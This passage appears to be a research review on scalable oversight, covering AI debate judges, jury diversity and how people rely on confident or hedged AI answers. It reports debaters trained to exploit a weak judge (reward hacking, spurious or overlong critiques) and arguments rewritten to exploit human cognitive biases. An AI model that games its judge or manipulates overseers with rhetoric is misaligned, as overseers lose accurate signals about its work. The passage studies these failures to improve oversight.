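A panel of judges might correct an individual judge's false belief. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, then made a theoretical case for diverse juries. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges with different personas, drawn at random from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

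In three-judge panels of identical models, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels that drew on several models, the first rate fell to 18.7% and the second rose to 25.8%. Diversity seems to help, but the researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they could not tell which mattered. Laddha and colleagues studied a related format, in which AI judges debate one another, and found that no group of small models did better than its strongest member.

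### When manner sways the judge

Even a judge with no prior belief may respond to how the debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants did not read the stories and had to decide from the debate alone.

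In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a bias. The rewritten side kept returning to the facts it had presented first, argued at greater length, relied on logical fallacies, or used legal and forensic jargon. The researchers had the correct and incorrect sides rewritten equally often.

Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when that side had the rewritten arguments, and 49.7% of the time when the other side had them. The average shift towards the rewritten side was half this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm any of them individually.

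Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the 8.6-point shift is not an estimate of how much rhetoric matters in ordinary debates. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the experiment does not show that debaters would learn these techniques through training. Without a consultancy group for comparison, it cannot show whether an opponent reduced the effect of the rhetoric.

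Only 88 of the 297 people who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the rewritten side afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no more accurate. The rewritten side was right half the time, so distrusting it did not help much.

Paying attention to physical evidence sometimes helped. In a story about a stolen necklace, the main clue was the marks the thief's heels left in a carpet. Among participants who explained their decision, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. In the easiest story, though, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

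Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. There were only four stories, and they varied widely in difficulty, so differences between the stories could account for much of the gap.

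### Why judge confidence was informative in only one study

An overseer might want to give more weight to confident judges. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of the roughly one in four who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Liu and colleagues found no such relationship. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

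The difference looks too large to be due to chance alone. One likely cause is the choice of questions. For each detective story, Liu and colleagues picked as the wrong answer the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Overall accuracy was only about 52%, and on the hardest story, most of the people who explained their choice had accused the wrong suspect. When the wrong answer is more plausible, the people it convinces most may also be the most confident. In Carro and colleagues' study, a participant who had heard of Concorde could use that knowledge to judge the debate about supersonic flight.

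The rewritten arguments may have further weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Each additional point of confidence came with 19% higher odds of having chosen the rewritten side, though this was barely statistically significant. If rhetoric makes people more confident in whichever side uses it, confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy. Nobody has varied both the questions and the rhetoric in one experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

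UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether developers could improve training by weighting human judgments by confidence. Carro and colleagues tried this by combining their participants' answers into 72 groups of three. After debate, a simple majority was right in 45 groups and a confidence-weighted vote in 47. The weighted vote also led by two groups before the debate, so debate did not make confidence more useful. Weighting could make the result worse if judges respond to rhetoric as they did in the detective stories.

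### Training a model against an opponent

The debaters described so far did not learn from the judge's verdicts. If developers use those verdicts as rewards, debaters can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can limit this exploitation. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

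The judge voted eight times on each solution. If the judge accepted it six times, the model earned 0.75 for the solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as the critic and earned the remaining 0.25 for its critique. Averaging the votes reduces only the judge's random errors.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, as the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy with a critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the known answers. Accuracy with a critic also held up as training continued, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the small difference in peak accuracy. On a task without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked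 and stop training there.

This result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early tests without a limit, the critiques grew longer during training, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar experiment, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

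The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested had no such training, and they seldom invented objections. An incentive to find flaws is also an incentive to invent them, and training strengthens both. Letting the proposer answer the critic may offer some protection. These rebuttals added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. But when Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, which the model learned to exploit faster, rebuttals compensated for the judge's weakness.

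## How people respond to confident and hesitant errors

A confidence gate, a second attempt or a debate can warn an overseer about an answer, but the overseer still has to respond sensibly. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. The same people often do both. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers. When it was right, they stayed wrong on 281 of the 481 questions they had first got wrong.

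Hedges might reduce overreliance, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers had no hedge in their wording. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

How people respond to confident and hesitant errors depends partly on whether they later learn which answers were right, and overseers of hard tasks often do not learn this.

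### Judging answers without feedback

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. They could read the model's explanation but not its token probabilities, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were right.

In the first experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own confidence, read from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a small version of GPT-4o. People's estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, and people greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which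 makes it easier for token probabilities to score well. The gap could be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions, but the explanations still did not convey information that the token probabilities contained.

For the other 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and began each with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step, so they understood the hedges. Their estimates also rose with length, although length was no guide to accuracy. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for one-sentence answers that gave no reasons.

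Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its token probabilities, using only the judgments from their existing experiments where the wording happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model was right in 39%.

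### Experiments that vary the hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests hedged wording more directly. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to pick it out of 24. The person normally sees only the AI's message, not the piece it picked. The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 people, about 42 in each of five groups, and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece in only about 36% of the moves.

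| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably because people could compare it with what they had asked for, even though the AI sounded no less confident.

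In the third group, the researchers used the right answers to place the hedges, so the results show the largest effect that hedges could have had in this study. Every hedged move was wrong, but participants still accepted 34% of these moves, compared with 59% of the same moves without a hedge. They had no feedback that could teach them that a hedged move was always wrong.

The fourth group tested something closer to what a real system could do. The researchers had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely across pieces. With these hedges, people accepted fewer right moves and did not become significantly better at rejecting wrong ones. For the 13 right moves that carried an unnecessary hedge, the acceptance rate was 49%, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge.

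In that experiment, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were placed little better than at random. The experiment shows that people will act on uninformative hedges, but not how they would act on an uncertainty signal of ordinary quality.

Hedges might also make unhedged answers look safer, which would make confident errors more dangerous. Poelitz and colleagues' results on this are inconclusive. When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, participants accepted 62% of the unhedged wrong moves, up from 56% without hedging. When the researchers placed the hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%.

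In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with a model's help. First-person hedges from the model reduced overreliance and increased the share of questions participants answered correctly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that impersonal phrases such as "there is uncertainty" worked less well.

In another study on medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying uncertainty with 192 people. The AI had answered half the questions wrongly. One group saw a stated confidence score for the whole answer, a second saw one for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw individual words shaded by token probability. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because the scores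 themselves felt like a check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2025 experiment with 400 people. Disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on it.

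### When checking raises confidence in a wrong answer

People in most of these experiments had little opportunity to check an answer. But in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 UK freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a probability for each option, read an answer from GPT-4, revised their probabilities, researched the question without AI, and then revised their probabilities again. The researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

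At the end, people without the suggestions were right 74% of the time and people with them 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

On average, the research also made people more confident in the AI's wrong answers. It raised their confidence in the right answers more, so it was still of some use. Many people said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as support.

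An individual can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer after looking for a contradiction and finding none. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer should become 83% sure if they find no contradiction and 27% sure if they find one. Among people who start out 75% sure of wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall to about 60%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that participants treated an unsuccessful search as stronger evidence than it was. The AI's suggestions for what to look up did not help much. For the questions the AI had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

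Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. This is plausible, but the AI was wrong on only twelve questions, and the available sources on those questions may have misled non-experts anyway. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no group that did the research without first seeing the AI's answer. The researchers also did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so the result applies to wrong answers in general, not to confident errors in particular.

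### Why earlier results may have looked better

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that even simple conversation could help a person supervise a model. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts, they found that people did best on general-knowledge questions when they did not talk to the model at all. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, while those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6.

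They suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and the model is right on a share $a$ of the rest, the pair is right on

$$k + (1-k)\,a$$

of them. With $k$ at 30% and $a$ at 60%, that is 72%. If the model is also right on 60% of the questions the person knows, the pair beats it by 12 points although the person never detects an error by examining an answer. Once the model is right 95% of the time, the pair beats it by only 1.5 points. More importantly, the strategy never catches an error on a question the person cannot already answer, which is where scalable oversight is supposed to help.

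The transcripts fit this explanation but do not prove it. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, however carefully people examine what the model tells them. The pattern also did not appear in a second task, in which people answered questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, and few of them could have known the answers in advance.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller study, in which 192 people used GPT-3.5 to answer similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it freely were right only 69%. Those who first saw the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%.

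The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in these studies date from 2023, and current models are much more accurate. Deferring to a current model would probably work better on average, but it is less clear whether people would be better or worse at noticing the errors that remain.

### How the AI's confidence affects people's own

An overseer may decide what to check based on how doubtful they feel, and an AI system's confidence can change that feeling. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI system that displayed its confidence as a number, and 40 alone again. Half the participants learned after each profile whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were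 right on 64%.

While participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's confidence. It stayed closer after they stopped working with the AI if they had received no feedback, but among those who had received feedback, any lasting shift was too small to be statistically significant. Before participants worked with the AI, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate (correlation 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later stages.

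About three-quarters of participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made their calibration worse. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration rejected more of its right advice and accepted less of its wrong advice. An AI that sounds sure can therefore lead to overreliance, but it can also make people surer of themselves and so less inclined to listen to it.

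Every participant worked with the AI in the middle stage, so practice may have caused some of the change. Unusually high or low confidence also tends to become less extreme when people are measured again. The difference between the groups with and without feedback is better evidence that the AI's influence can be reduced, though it was small.

### What a few confident errors do to trust

When people learn from feedback that an AI's confident answer was wrong, their trust in it can suffer for a long time. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises,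 so nobody could look up the answers. The experiments covered about 18,000 rounds.

Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. For one group, the AI was wrong in every round from 11 to 15 while stating 70–100% confidence, and then it returned to normal. This group bet about 5 cents a round and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time. A control group that saw no such errors bet 7 cents a round and judged the answers correctly 89% of the time.

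In another group, the AI gave five right answers with low confidence instead. This damaged trust less but cost participants almost as much money. They earned 4.2 cents a round afterwards, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet in the last 20 rounds | Correct judgments in the last 20 rounds | Earnings per round after the errors |
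|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five confident errors, people eventually became almost as good as the control group at judging when the AI was right, but they were still less willing to act on its answers and bet 1.5 cents less per round.

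Some of this caution was sensible, since participants could not know that the bad stretch was over. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the errors' confidence from the effect of their number, because the group with five confident errors saw more errors than the one or two expected in five normal rounds. No group saw extra hesitant errors, but the control group saw ordinary ones in about 30% of rounds and still learned to bet more over time. Trust can evidently grow despite hesitant errors, at least when low confidence is a reliable warning.

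### Whether people can learn to correct the signal

If an AI system is always too confident, its users might learn to discount its claims. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for a second, saw the AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and its stated confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. Each color had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful cue. Participants learned the result after each trial. The AI was right in half of the trials, and the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy.

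| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for an AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people in that group did not learn to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

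Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the person's belief $v$ that it is right is given by

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is the weight they give to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's surprise, the gap between $v$ and the outcome. The change in $w$ is also proportional to $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which grows in magnitude as the AI's confidence moves away from 50%.

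This could explain why confident errors do so much damage. The researchers estimated that people started with an average $b$ of 0.60 and $w$ of 0.69, which means they would expect an answer given with 90% confidence to have an 89% chance of being right. With a learning rate of 0.18, one wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers their estimate for the next 90%-confidence answer to 76%, while one wrong answer at 60% confidence lowers it only to 87%. This learning rate is only illustrative, since the estimated rates differed between people and between right and wrong answers.

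The experiment was generous to participants in one important respect. Confidence separated the AI's right and wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 by the paper's own formula for generating it, so an ideal judge would have been right 97% of the time. The AUROC of stated confidence in the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested was 0.54 to 0.75. If half the answers are right and confidence follows bell curves of the same shape, the best anyone can do is

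$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.65, that is 61%. Practice can therefore correct poor calibration but not poor discrimination.

### Agreement can matter more than confidence

Experienced people may pay little attention to an AI's confidence when they have other cues. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In part of each game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI agents with stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The study covers 1,440 such decisions.

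The teams used the AI well on the whole. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, while an AI picked at random was right 59% of the time. The rate of overreliance, measured here as giving up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, was 1.7%. The rate of underreliance, or staying wrong when an AI had the right answer, was 3.9%.

When teams changed their answers, they followed agreement with or between the AIs in 55% of cases and their own knowledge in 35%. They followed the AIs' confidence in only 2.2% of cases, and were then right 52.3% of the time. Those percentages come from 32 decisions at most, so they are weak evidence of how useful the confidence was, but they do show that these players rarely cited it. One team had the same answer as an AI that was 95% confident, but switched to the other AI's answer, which was correct and came with 80% confidence, because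 that AI's explanation referred to the actual question.

Teams' overreliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, and their underreliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer. The study cannot show what caused the teams' decisions, because they chose how to use the AIs and the study did not randomize confidence. Still, an error that the overseer already shares seems especially hard to correct, even when another AI gives the right answer.

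Most of these experiments showed people only one answer to each question, so they do not show how people respond to stable and noisy errors. The closest evidence concerns contradictions within a single answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another 2025 experiment, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people overrelied less when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. People may well react similarly when two attempts disagree, but only if they see both.

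### What the two kinds of error cost

A confident error does the most direct harm when nobody detects it, because people are likely to accept it. If they do detect it, they may reject good advice later, as in the betting game. Rejecting an AI's advice after such an error is sometimes right. In the trivia games, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately stopped it from answering by itself for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing AIs this way than they would have by leaving them all active. Most teams acted too late, though one strong team silenced AIs too readily and lost points.

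Hedging has the opposite cost, since it makes people reject right answers too. The puzzle experiment allows a rough calculation. When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, they lowered acceptance by about 16 percentage points on the wrong moves they marked and 37 points on the right ones. If accepting a wrong answer costs $K$ times as much as rejecting a right one, hedging pays when the share of hedged answers that are wrong is above

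$$\frac{0.37}{0.37 + 0.16K}$$

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, about 70% of hedged answers would have to be wrong to justify hedging. If it is ten times as bad, 19% is enough. *Wrong with Confidence* found that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, which would justify hedging once accepting a wrong answer is about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. These thresholds are approximate, because the two effects behind them come from only 42 moves and could partly be chance.

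A hedge on every answer would not show people which ones to check. Over a single session, people would probably trust all the answers less, as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did when they read "I am not sure". Over months, they might stop noticing the hedge. The experiments were too short to test that, but Li and Steyvers' results hint at it. By the end, the people who had failed to learn that the AI's confidence was reversed gave it almost no weight.
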